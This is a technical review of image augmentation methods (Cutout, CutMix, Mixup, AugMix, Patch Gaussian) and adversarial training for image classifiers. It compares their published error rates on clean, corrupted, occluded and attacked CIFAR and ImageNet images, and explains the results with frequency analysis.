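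Similar gains also occur outside image classification. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) tested two networks that recognise birds from recordings, and adversarial training with a suitable radius improved the performance of both on unaltered audio. This is not direct evidence about photographs, but together with the gains on MNIST and from AdvProp, it is evidence that adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy. The loss is well documented for standard PGD training on CIFAR and ImageNet at radii of 4/255 and above.

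## Masking and adversarial training on the same occlusion and corruption tests

Results for masking and for adversarial training usually come from separate papers, with different networks and training recipes. In a 2019 workshop paper, Chun and colleagues tested both on the same images. They trained PyramidNet-200 on CIFAR-100 with each method and measured its error on clean images, on the 75 corrupted versions of the test set, on images with a black square over the centre, and under a one-step FGSM attack. They also included Mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels without hiding any part of either image. All figures are error rates in percent.

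| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Occluded | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.45 | 45.11 | 72.19 | 84.20 |
| Cutout | 16.53 | 51.65 | 27.00 | 91.07 |
| CutMix | 14.23 | 49.83 | 32.16 | 88.88 |
| Mixup | 15.63 | 42.81 | 56.80 | 63.85 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.49 | 42.01 | 73.23 | 85.08 |
| Adversarial training | 26.85 | 51.85 | 93.59 | 51.80 |

Cutout lowered the error on occluded images by 45 points and barely changed clean error, but it raised the error on corrupted images by 6.5 points. By comparison, leaving out random crops and flips, which most people would consider a serious mistake on CIFAR-100, raised corruption error by only 3.6 points. CutMix showed a similar pattern to Cutout but had lower clean error. Mixup was the only method in the table that lowered all four errors.

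Adversarial training lowered error only under attack. The adversarially trained network classified 6% of occluded images correctly, compared with 28% after ordinary training and 73% after Cutout. The black square changes a quarter of the pixels, many of them by far more than the 8 levels used in adversarial training, so there was little reason to expect protection. About half of the 21-point increase in error on occluded images matches the increase in clean error, and Chun and colleagues do not explain the rest.

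Cutout and adversarial training have almost the same corruption error. The Cutout network is accurate on clean images but loses 35 points of accuracy when they are corrupted. The adversarially trained network loses only 25 points, compared with 29 for the ordinary network, but it starts from a much higher clean error. It therefore ranks above the ordinary network if robustness is measured by the drop from clean accuracy, but below it if robustness is measured by error on corrupted images.

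### Results by type of corruption

Chun and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 results by type of corruption for four of their networks. These four don't include adversarial training, but they do include a closely related method, adversarial logit pairing, which also trains on attacked images and adds a penalty when the network's outputs for an image and its attacked copy differ. Its overall errors, 24.75% on clean images and 50.04% on corrupted ones, are similar to those of adversarial training.

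| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.62 | 46.77 | 30.66 | 38.65 |
| Cutout | 89.77 | 51.40 | 34.24 | 43.20 |
| Gaussian noise | 54.63 | 48.42 | 31.54 | 38.48 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 69.94 | 51.75 | 40.62 | 44.70 |

Cutout increased the error on every group of corruptions, and by far the most on noise. Only three of the 15 corruptions are noise, but they account for almost half of the total increase. The Cutout network misclassified nearly 90% of the noisy images.

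Logit pairing did best on noise, where Cutout did worst. It lowered the error on noise by 5 points but raised it by 10 points on weather and 6 on digital corruptions. The weather group includes fog and the digital group includes contrast, the two corruptions on which Rusak and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet networks lost the most. Of these two methods, logit pairing is the better choice for noisy images and Cutout for foggy ones, although ordinary training beats both on weather corruptions.

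Training with Gaussian noise gave the lowest average corruption error in the first table, but all of the improvement came from the noise group, which includes Gaussian noise itself. Error on the blur and weather groups rose slightly.

### ImageNet

Chun and colleagues also tested masking on ImageNet with ResNet-50, but did not include an adversarially trained network. The table includes two controls. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to all the others. ShakeDrop adds random noise to the signals inside the network during training.

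| Training | Clean error | Occlusion error | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.68 | 46.01 | 78.58 | 86.63 | 64.99 | 80.24 | 77.55 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 29.72 | 79.94 | 85.37 | 65.34 | 81.87 | 78.01 |
| CutMix | 21.60 | 30.09 | 80.88 | 84.87 | 64.11 | 83.95 | 78.29 |
| Mixup | 22.58 | 44.20 | 73.09 | 81.49 | 58.83 | 74.42 | 71.88 |
| Label smoothing | 22.31 | 44.35 | 77.08 | 82.30 | 61.72 | 77.33 | 74.44 |
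| ShakeDrop and label smoothing | 21.92 | 42.85 | 74.47 | 82.15 | 60.47 | 75.67 | 73.10 |

The paper calls the figures for the four groups error rates, but they must be ratios to AlexNet's errors, because their average, weighted by the number of corruptions in each group, is exactly the mCE. For ordinary training, (3 × 78.58 + 4 × 86.63 + 4 × 64.99 + 4 × 80.24) / 15 = 77.55. The same calculation gives the mCE for Cutout. The group figures in this table therefore can't be compared with those for CIFAR-100.

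Cutout again helped a great deal with occlusion, and this time it also lowered clean error. It barely changed robustness to corruptions, with mCE rising by about half a point. Results improved slightly on blur and got slightly worse on noise and digital corruptions.

It is unclear why Cutout does so much more harm on CIFAR-100, but the size of the square may be part of the reason. The clean error matches that in the CutMix paper by Yun and colleagues, which suggests that both used a 16 by 16 square, twice as wide as the one DeVries and Taylor chose for CIFAR-100. A smaller square might do less harm on corrupted images, but it would presumably also protect less against a large occluder.

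### ShakeDrop and label smoothing as controls

Chun and colleagues argue that a well-chosen combination of methods that add little computation can improve overall robustness and outperform methods designed for robustness. For example, a CIFAR-100 network trained with Cutout, ShakeDrop and label smoothing had errors of 13.49% on clean images, 43.86% on corrupted ones and 26.33% on occluded ones, all lower than with ordinary training. These results suggest that Cutout may help with corruptions after all, but they don't separate its effect from those of ShakeDrop and label smoothing.

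ShakeDrop and label smoothing without Cutout gave a corruption error of 43.74%. Cutout contributed nothing to the improvement over the baseline. Measuring the effect of masking requires comparing two networks that differ only in whether they use it. The published results allow four such comparisons each for Cutout and CutMix. The next table gives the change in error, in percentage points, when each method is added to the starting recipe.

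| Starting recipe | Cutout: clean | Cutout: corrupted | Cutout: occluded | CutMix: clean | CutMix: corrupted | CutMix: occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.08 | +6.54 | −45.19 | −2.22 | +4.72 | −40.03 |
| Label smoothing | −1.12 | +2.24 | −47.37 | −1.18 | +4.51 | −38.72 |
| ShakeDrop | +0.83 | +5.63 | −52.50 | −1.27 | −1.01 | −42.86 |
| Both | −1.56 | +0.12 | −55.89 | −1.22 | +1.25 | −47.26 |

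Masking has a large effect on occlusion error in every row. Better accuracy on clean images can't explain this, because ShakeDrop and label smoothing lowered clean error from 16.45% to 15.05% but raised occlusion error from 72% to 82%. Masking more than reversed that increase.

Corruption error rose in seven of the eight comparisons and fell by about one point in the other, CutMix with ShakeDrop. The harm from Cutout depends heavily on the rest of the training recipe and almost disappears when both controls are present. I don't think the 0.12 points in the last row mean much, because clean error for CutMix differs by 0.24 points between the papers by Chun and colleagues and by Yun and colleagues, under what appear to be the same settings.

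Cutout's effect on clean error was less consistent than CutMix's. Cutout's effect ranged from 0.8 points worse to 1.6 points better, while CutMix improved clean error by at least 1.2 points every time. Mixup lowered clean, corruption and occlusion error in all four settings, reducing corruption error by 3.4 points on average.

The same problem arises on ImageNet. Cutout with label smoothing had an mCE of 76.54, better than the 77.55 of ordinary training but worse than the 74.44 of label smoothing alone. Adding CutMix to both controls improved occlusion accuracy, but it raised mCE from 73.10 to 76.14 and left clean error almost unchanged (21.90%, compared with 21.92% for the controls alone).

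Results with label smoothing also show that the attack test is a weak measure of robustness. On ImageNet, label smoothing lowered the error under FGSM from 91.85% to 73.60% without any training on attacked images. Chun and colleagues attribute such gains to less confident predictions. A single gradient step may be a poor way to attack a network trained on softened targets, so a stronger attack could remove much of the gain. The same doubt applies to CutMix, which also softens its targets and lowered FGSM error on ImageNet to 69.04%.

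### How fair the comparison with adversarial training is

Chun and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, for the adversarially trained network and stochastic gradient descent with momentum for the others. They do not report an ordinary network trained with Adam, so some of the increase in error could come from the optimiser. The 10.4-point increase in clean error is not suspiciously large, though, since Bunzel's comparison of published models found a mean loss of 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 at the same radius.

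The adversarially trained network was also trained with label smoothing, so its proper control is ordinary training with label smoothing, which had errors of 16.73% on clean images, 46.50% on corrupted ones and 74.40% on occluded ones. Adversarial training's error is still 5.4 percentage points higher on corrupted images and 19.2 points higher on occluded ones, so changing the control makes little difference.

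The choice of radius matters more. Chun and colleagues used only 8/255, and Kireev and colleagues later found on CIFAR-10 that a radius of 1/255 lowers corruption error while 8/255 raises it slightly. Chun and colleagues therefore compared masking with adversarial training at a radius suited to attacks, which gives little evidence about adversarial training chosen to help with corruptions. A small radius seems unlikely to help with occlusion, since a black square lies even further outside the changes it permits.

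The test uses the same attack as training, FGSM. Networks trained with FGSM at large radii can still fail against PGD, so the 51.80% error probably underestimates the worst-case error. This weakens the only result where adversarial training wins, although masking would hardly do better against a stronger attack.

### Corruption results in AugMix

In a second comparison, from the 2019 paper that introduced AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues tested Cutout, CutMix, Mixup and adversarial training on four smaller networks, so their averages depend less on one architecture. The table gives mean error rates in percent. The last column gives the share of neighbouring frames that a network labels differently in short videos where a change, such as a shift in brightness, grows from frame to frame.

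| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Changed labels, CIFAR-10 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 29.0 | 55.6 | 4.3 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 56.1 | 4.9 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 | 5.2 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | 55.2 | 2.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 38.3 | 1.6 |

Cutout and CutMix slightly improved clean accuracy but did not help with corruptions, whereas Mixup again did. Cutout was worse than ordinary training in seven of eight cases, but never by more than 2.1 points. This matches the direction of Chun and colleagues' result and suggests that their 6.5-point difference is at the high end.

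Adversarial training did better here than in Chun and colleagues' comparison. It lowered corruption error on CIFAR-10 for all four networks, by 1.8 points on average, and on CIFAR-100 for two of them. It also made predictions much steadier in the videos. But it more than tripled the error on clean images. Because it raised clean error on CIFAR-10 by 11.9 points and lowered corruption error by only 1.8, it would make fewer errors than ordinary training on a mixture of clean and corrupted images only if about 87% or more were corrupted.

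AugMix did far better than any of these methods, at almost no cost in clean accuracy. It works as follows:

1. Draw three chains of one to three simple operations, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Make a second altered copy in the same way, and train the network to give similar outputs for the original and both copies.

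If *p*, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's probabilities for the original and the two copies, the loss is

$$L(p, y) + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,m) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_2\,\|\,m)\Big), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{3}(p + p_1 + p_2)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second term, weighted by λ, is zero when all three outputs agree and grows as they differ more.

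Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on CIFAR-10-C with a WideResNet. Ordinary training had an error of 26.9%. Training on single random chains lowered it to 17.0%, and adding the second loss term lowered it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without the second term gave 13.1%, and the full method, which uses both, gave 11.2%. So most of the improvement comes from the variety of the altered images.

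None of AugMix's improvement comes from masking. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded Cutout from its operations, along with changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, because these might overlap with the test corruptions. Excluding Cutout was probably overcautious, since it hardly overlaps with a benchmark that contains no occlusions.

On ImageNet, AugMix lowered clean error from 23.9% to 22.4% and mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. The baseline ResNet-50 in the AugMix paper has an mCE three points higher than the baseline ResNet-50 that Chun and colleagues trained. This gap is more than six times the effect of Cutout on mCE, which is a good reason to compare methods only within a paper.

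### Occluders that resemble the training masks

Masking's clearest success is on occlusion, but the occlusion test closely resembles the training. Cutout trains on photographs with a blank square, and the test also covers photographs with a blank square. Yun and colleagues trained with squares of 16 by 16 pixels on CIFAR and 112 by 112 on ImageNet, and Chun and colleagues tested with occluders of exactly the same sizes. A network could therefore do well by learning to ignore blank squares, without becoming any better at recognising a dog behind a fence.

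Yun and colleagues compared their own method, CutMix, with Cutout and Mixup on partly blanked-out ImageNet photographs. In one test, they varied the size of a blank hole at the centre from nothing to the whole image. In the other, they blanked out everything except the centre. Cutout and CutMix improved accuracy considerably in both tests, while Mixup helped only a little. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, although its training images contain no blank holes. Cutout's training images also lack the blank frame used in the second test.

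The paper by Chun and colleagues is not independent confirmation, because the two papers probably describe the same networks. They have the same six authors, and their ImageNet errors under FGSM agree to the first decimal place for ordinary training, Mixup, Cutout and CutMix. Chun and colleagues' paper does add CIFAR-100 results, in which Cutout beat CutMix on occlusion by 5 points, though some of that lead may come from Cutout's training on images with blank squares.

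Both papers cover the image with a flat, neutral colour. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, changed the colour and got a much less favourable result for ordinary Cutout. They used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes, and trained one network with black squares and another with squares in a colour from the image. They chose that colour by sorting the image's pixels into two clusters by colour and taking the centre of the denser one. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer.

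| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, coloured squares | Transformer, clean | Transformer, coloured squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 65.52% | 61.57% | 42.48% | 38.95% |
| Black Cutout | 66.56% | 62.30% | 41.73% | 38.53% |
| Coloured Cutout | 66.85% | 65.7% | 41.76% | 41.27% |

The coloured squares lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 3.9 points when it was trained without masking. Training with black squares did not reduce this drop, which was then 4.3 points. The black-square network was slightly more accurate on occluded images only because it was slightly more accurate on clean ones. Training with coloured squares reduced the drop to 1.2 points. The transformer results follow the same pattern, except that neither kind of Cutout improved the transformer's clean accuracy.

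This is fairly strong evidence that some of Cutout's protection is specific to the colour of the mask. However, the squares are 16 pixels wide and cover at most a sixteenth of the image, so the test is much milder than one that hides a quarter. The confidence intervals, about one point either way, account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs. CutMix's success with blank holes also shows that protection can carry over between very different fills, at least when the training fills are varied, so black Cutout's protection may carry over less well because its fill never varies.

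King and colleagues also tested existing ImageNet networks on 80 photographs covered by stripes. Classical convolutional networks did worst with black stripes and best with stripes in a colour from the background. People tended the other way, with 87.4% accuracy for black stripes and 85.5% for background colours. Black occluders therefore seem unusually disruptive to convolutional networks. In the black-square test, Cutout may partly be correcting this reaction to black rather than the loss of the hidden pixels.

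### Mixing methods since 2024

More recent papers mostly compare one mixing method with another. CutMix sets label weights by the pasted area, even if the rectangle hides the whole object or shows only background. *SUMix* (Qin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead sets them according to how similar the network's internal features for the mixture are to those for each original. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this lowered CutMix's clean error from 21.83% to 20.22% and its corruption error from 56.94% to 55.69%.

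The SUMix paper also tests occlusion on ImageNet by hiding from 0 to 100% of each image in randomly chosen patches of 16 by 16 pixels. SUMix improved the accuracy of all four mixing methods tested. Scattered patches are a better test than one central square because they resemble the training masks less. But the comparison includes no network trained without mixing, so it can't show how much of the occlusion accuracy comes from mixing itself.

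Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*, compare a wider range of methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. These are their results as error rates:

| Method | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 20.55% | 53.34% |
| FMix | 21.09% | 49.42% |
| PuzzleMix | 20.04% | 48.96% |
| AutoMix | 19.98% | 49.25% |
| AdAutoMix | 18.45% | 48.56% |
| S²-FracMix | 17.26% | 46.16% |

CutMix has the highest corruption error here, as it does among the four methods Qin and colleagues compare. FMix, which replaces CutMix's rectangle with irregular shapes, does 4 to 6 points better on corruptions in both papers, so the shape of the mask may matter. Clean error doesn't reliably predict corruption error, since FMix is slightly worse than CutMix on clean images in the later paper. The table again has no row for ordinary training.

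S²-FracMix is more a mixing method than a masking one. It takes prominent patches from an image, blends in a fractal pattern, rotates some parts and blurs others, then blends the enlarged patches back into the same image. It also switches at random between this and three simpler mixing methods. The blurring resembles one of the four groups of test corruptions, so some of the gain may come from this overlap, but the paper does not report results for that group separately.

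Islam and colleagues report another comparison that uses the test procedure of PixMix, an earlier fractal method. Corruption errors were 48.0% for Mixup, 51.5% for CutMix and 35.4% for AugMix, the same order as in 2019. PixMix reached 30.5% and S²-FracMix 27.8%, so progress on corruptions has come from methods that add varied patterns to the image, and CutMix is still well behind.

The recent benchmarks also make CutMix's gain on clean images look less dependable. On ImageNet, Islam and colleagues report that CutMix lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 70.04% to 68.95% and raised ResNet-50's from 76.83% to 77.17%. Yun and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.3 points for ResNet-50, but they trained for 300 epochs, whereas Islam and colleagues trained for only 100. Small networks with short training may lack the capacity or time to benefit from harder images. The mixtures may also have been milder.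 Qin and colleagues report the same 68.95%, and their setting for convolutional networks draws λ mostly close to 0 or 1, so many mixtures consist almost entirely of one image.

### Large pretrained models

Most of these networks were trained only on CIFAR or ImageNet. Many people now fine-tune a model already trained on a much larger collection, which means training it further on their own images. Masking during fine-tuning could have different effects, because the earlier training images may already have included many partly hidden objects.

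Islam and colleagues fine-tuned two such models on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 types of car. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 from images without labels. They report only clean accuracy. The table gives the accuracy without augmentation and the change in percentage points with each method:

| Model and photographs | No augmentation | Mixup | CutMix | S²-FracMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
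| CLIP ResNet-50, birds | 79.97% | +0.25 | −0.68 | +2.50 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, cars | 87.10% | +1.17 | +1.14 | +2.53 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S, birds | 88.64% | +0.37 | −0.05 | +0.33 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S, cars | 88.30% | +0.02 | +0.23 | +0.38 |

CutMix gained 1.1 points in one case, lost 0.7 in another and made almost no difference to DINOv2. The paper says S²-FracMix is best in all four settings, but Mixup is slightly ahead on birds with DINOv2. Both models are also small by current standards, regardless of the size of their training datasets.

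*InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), a later extension of the method by the same group, uses a generative model to edit prominent patches. Its networks include CLIP, and its tests include corruption and occlusion. Because it changes the appearance of patches instead of hiding them, even a large gain would not be evidence for masking. None of the comparisons described here tests masking against adversarial training on occluded and corrupted images for a large pretrained model.

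### Which gains come from masking itself

Papers claim that masking improves accuracy on occluded, clean and corrupted images. The evidence is strongest for occluded images, where masking helps regardless of what else is in the training recipe. ShakeDrop and label smoothing on their own make CIFAR-100 networks worse on the same test. Masking also improves clean accuracy in many settings, but the gain depends on the network, the length of training and the other regularisation. Masking does not improve accuracy on corrupted images, and improvements from combined recipes come from the other ingredients.

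Whether to use Cutout then depends on how often objects are covered. On Chun and colleagues' CIFAR-100 figures, Cutout prevents 45 errors per hundred occluded images and adds 6.5 per hundred corrupted ones. Among images that are either occluded or corrupted, it therefore makes fewer errors overall if more than about one in eight is occluded. This threshold assumes occluders like the training masks, and could be much higher for others. If Cutout prevented only 0.7 errors per hundred occluded images, as King and colleagues found for black Cutout against coloured squares, about nine in ten images would have to be occluded. This second threshold is only an illustration, because the two studies used different datasets and occluders of different sizes.

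## Why deleting pixels does not protect against noise, and what adding noise to a patch changes

Chun and colleagues' Cutout network misclassified nearly nine in ten noisy images, well above the rate for the same network trained without Cutout. The best available explanation is that noise and a blank square both destroy pixels but remove different kinds of information, so training on one doesn't necessarily help with the other. The difference shows up when an image is split into frequencies.

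### Image frequencies

The Fourier transform splits any image into a sum of striped patterns, each with its own stripe width, direction and strength. The wider the stripes, the lower the frequency. In a photograph 32 pixels wide, the lowest-frequency pattern has one light and one dark band across the picture, while the highest alternates between light and dark at every pixel. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground or the rough shape of an animal, while high frequencies carry fur, sharp edges and speckle.

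Photographs are much stronger at low frequencies (coarse patterns) than at high ones (fine patterns). Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel, so it is equally strong at all frequencies. Suppose a photograph has strength 10 at a low frequency and 0.5 at a high one, and the noise has strength 1 at both. The coarse pattern is ten times as strong as the noise, but the fine pattern is only half as strong as the noise and is mostly lost.

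Fog and low contrast do the opposite. Lowering the contrast to a fraction *c* moves every pixel towards the image's average colour $\bar{x}$, so the change to the image is

$$\tilde{x} - x = -(1 - c)(x - \bar{x})$$

This is a scaled copy of the image with its average colour subtracted, so it is also strongest at low frequencies. Fog is mostly low-frequency because it varies slowly across the image.

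Networks can use both the coarse and the fine detail in an image. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy was above 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and about 50% when only fine detail remained, so faint that people could hardly see it.

### How noise training and adversarial training change the frequencies a network uses

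Yin and colleagues then measured how sensitive networks are to each frequency. They added a single striped pattern of fixed strength to the test images, recorded the error, and repeated this for every stripe width and direction. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial attacks made far fewer errors at high frequencies and slightly more at the very lowest. When the added noise was random but restricted to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

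The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy in percent on seven of the 15 corruptions. In the "low-pass" column, a filter removes fine detail before the image reaches the network. AutoAugment appears here without its brightness and contrast operations.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
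| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 85.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 70.7 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Mean of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |
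| mCE, ordinary = 1 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.083 | 0.892 | 0.638 |

Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise by 25 points and lowered it on contrast by 25. The low-pass filter, which adds no noise, also improved accuracy on noise and blur and reduced it on fog and contrast. This is good evidence that the loss of fine detail causes much of the trade-off.

The evidence is weaker for adversarial training. Accuracy fell by 17 points on fog but only 5 on contrast, less than the 9-point fall on clean images. But Kireev and colleagues found that accuracy fell on both fog and contrast even with a small perturbation radius.

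Adversarial training raised mean accuracy on corrupted images but made mCE worse. It made about 2.7 times as many errors as the ordinary network on fog and 2.6 times as many on brightness, where the ordinary network makes few errors. In mCE, these ratios outweigh its gains on noise and blur.

The frequency account also fails for fog, which shows that matching the frequencies of a corruption is not enough to protect against it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. The mean over the five severities fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, even though the network had become more robust to added low-frequency patterns. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because photographs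 contain little there, but cannot ignore low ones without losing accuracy.

AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off. It beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation and had slightly higher clean accuracy. But it did worse than ordinary training at some individual frequencies, so more varied training does not guarantee robustness to everything.

### Why a Cutout network still relies on fine detail

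Cutout does not penalize a network for using high frequencies. In the numerical example above, the fine pattern keeps its strength of 0.5 everywhere outside the blank square, and no noise hides it, so fine detail such as fur predicts the label there as well as before. Fur may even become more useful, since a square can hide an animal's outline but rarely covers all of its fur.

Lopes and colleagues found signs of this when they applied the striped-pattern test to networks trained with Cutout. The first layer responded strongly to high frequencies, and adding high-frequency patterns to images still caused many errors. Networks trained with Gaussian noise filtered out fine detail in the first layer, which made them more robust but discarded information that helps with clean images. Lopes and colleagues think Cutout may improve clean accuracy because networks trained with it use fine detail.

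These comparisons used much stronger settings than the main experiments, with Cutout squares of 22 pixels instead of 12 on CIFAR-10, and noise up to ten times as strong. The results therefore show the direction of the effect better than its size. They also come from only a few networks, and nobody has shown that greater use of fine detail explains all of the increase in error on noisy images that Chun and colleagues found.

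### The Patch Gaussian algorithm

Lopes and colleagues wanted a network to keep using fine detail where it is reliable without being misled by it where it is not. Their method, Patch Gaussian, adds noise to one square of each training image:

1. Choose the side *W* of the square. It is fixed on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the program draws it uniformly up to a maximum.
2. Pick a random pixel as the centre. As in Cutout, the square may extend past the edge.
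3. Draw a noise strength *s* uniformly between 0 and $\sigma_{\max}$, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation *s* to every colour value in the square, and cut the results back to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Leave the rest of the image and the label unchanged.

This fits the general formula for masking, with the noisy image as the fill:

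$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot \text{clip}(x + s\,n), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

If the square covers the whole image, the method becomes ordinary training with Gaussian noise. If the noise is extremely strong, it destroys almost all the original content in the square, and the method approaches Cutout. Both then remove a similar amount of information, but the results look different because the noise fills the square with random extreme colours instead of one flat colour.

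The usual maximum, $\sigma_{\max} = 1$, lies between these limits. Even at that strength, a colour value of 0.5 has a 38% chance of staying strictly between 0 and 1 after the noise is added, and bright areas remain brighter than dark ones on average. Half of the squares have a noise strength below 0.5. The network therefore trains on squares that range from nearly clean to barely recognisable.

### Choosing the patch size and noise strength

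Lopes and colleagues tried many settings for each method and discarded those whose clean accuracy fell below a threshold, which was 96.5% for WideResNet on CIFAR-10. From the rest, they chose the setting with the highest value of

$$R = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\sigma} \text{acc}(\sigma) - \text{acc}_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \sigma \in \{0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.8,\ 1.0\}$$

where acc(σ) is accuracy on test images with Gaussian noise of strength σ. If no setting reached the threshold, they took the one with the highest clean accuracy.

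For WideResNet, this gave a 12-pixel square for Cutout, a maximum strength of 0.1 for whole-image noise, and a 25-pixel square with a maximum strength of 1.0 for Patch Gaussian. Allowing for the overhang, the Patch Gaussian square covers about 40% of a CIFAR image on average, and the Cutout square about 12%. Patch Gaussian therefore adds far more noise in total than whole-image noise does, but leaves most of a typical image clean.

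Lopes and colleagues argue that this procedure avoids tuning to the corruption benchmark, but it does so only partly, because Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's corruptions. Selecting for robustness to noise is also a strange way to choose the size of the Cutout square, since Cutout does not help with noise. The comparison with the usual 16-pixel square is fairer to Cutout.

### Results on CIFAR-10

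The table gives results for WideResNet-28-10. Each mCE is relative to ordinary training, so values below 1 are improvements. The last column is calculated from the two before it, given that three of the benchmark's 15 corruptions are noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Cutout, selected (12 pixels) | 96.8% | 1.265 | 1.185 | 1.59 |
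| Cutout, 16 pixels | 97.0% | 1.002 | 0.953 | 1.20 |
| Gaussian noise, whole image | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 | 0.46 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 1.049 | 1.157 | 0.62 |

Cutout with a 16-pixel square gave the highest clean accuracy and left mCE almost unchanged, because that average combines a 20% rise in errors on noise with a 5% fall on the other corruptions. The 12-pixel square had lower clean accuracy and a higher mCE of 1.265. This gap in mCE is surprisingly large for two such similar squares, and Lopes and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the 1.265 may be partly due to chance.

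Whole-image noise reduced errors on noise by more than half, but it left average error on the other corruptions unchanged and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Patch Gaussian reduced errors on noise by almost as much, lowered errors on the other corruptions by 14%, and slightly raised clean accuracy. Adversarial training helped with noise, but it is the only method in the table that did worse than ordinary training on all three of clean accuracy, mCE, and mCE without noise.

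Cutout did better on Shake-Shake, a network that randomly mixes the signals from two parallel branches during training. The 16-pixel square improved both measures, raising clean accuracy from 96.8% to 97.5% and lowering mCE to 0.912. The improvement in mCE came entirely from corruptions other than noise, for which mCE was 0.872. By the same calculation, Cutout made about 7% more errors on noise than ordinary training did. Patch Gaussian had a clean accuracy of 97.2% and an mCE of 0.713 on this network.

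### Smaller gains on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%, despite the claim in the paper's title to improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy. The selection procedure allowed this loss because the clean-accuracy threshold for this network was 76.0%. The larger ResNet-200 reached 78.7% clean accuracy with Patch Gaussian and 78.6% with ordinary training. Lopes and colleagues conclude that the method improves both clean accuracy and robustness when the network is large relative to the dataset.

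On ImageNet, without the extra JPEG compression, Patch Gaussian reduced ResNet-50's errors by about 42% on each of the three kinds of noise but by only 3% on average over the other nine corruptions. The noise corruptions therefore account for about four fifths of the improvement in mCE, compared with slightly less than half for WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Adding noise to the whole image raised errors by 7% on fog and 5% on contrast, while Patch Gaussian reduced them by 2% and 4%.

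In another comparison, the average hides this difference. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures of training photographs with those of paintings, so that a network has to rely more on shape. When Lopes and colleagues retuned Patch Gaussian to accept a lower clean accuracy, it had the same mCE as a network trained on ordinary and stylized photographs, 0.693 relative to AlexNet. When the noise corruptions were excluded from the average, the network trained with stylized photographs did better, at 0.699 against 0.718.

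### Training noise that resembles the test corruptions

Leaving out the three noise corruptions is only a partial check, because other corruptions in the benchmark may also resemble noise. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), developed a way to measure such resemblance. They take a network trained without the augmentations under study and record how much an image operation changes the outputs of its last hidden layer, averaged over a fixed set of images. Call this average change *f*. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

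$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|$$

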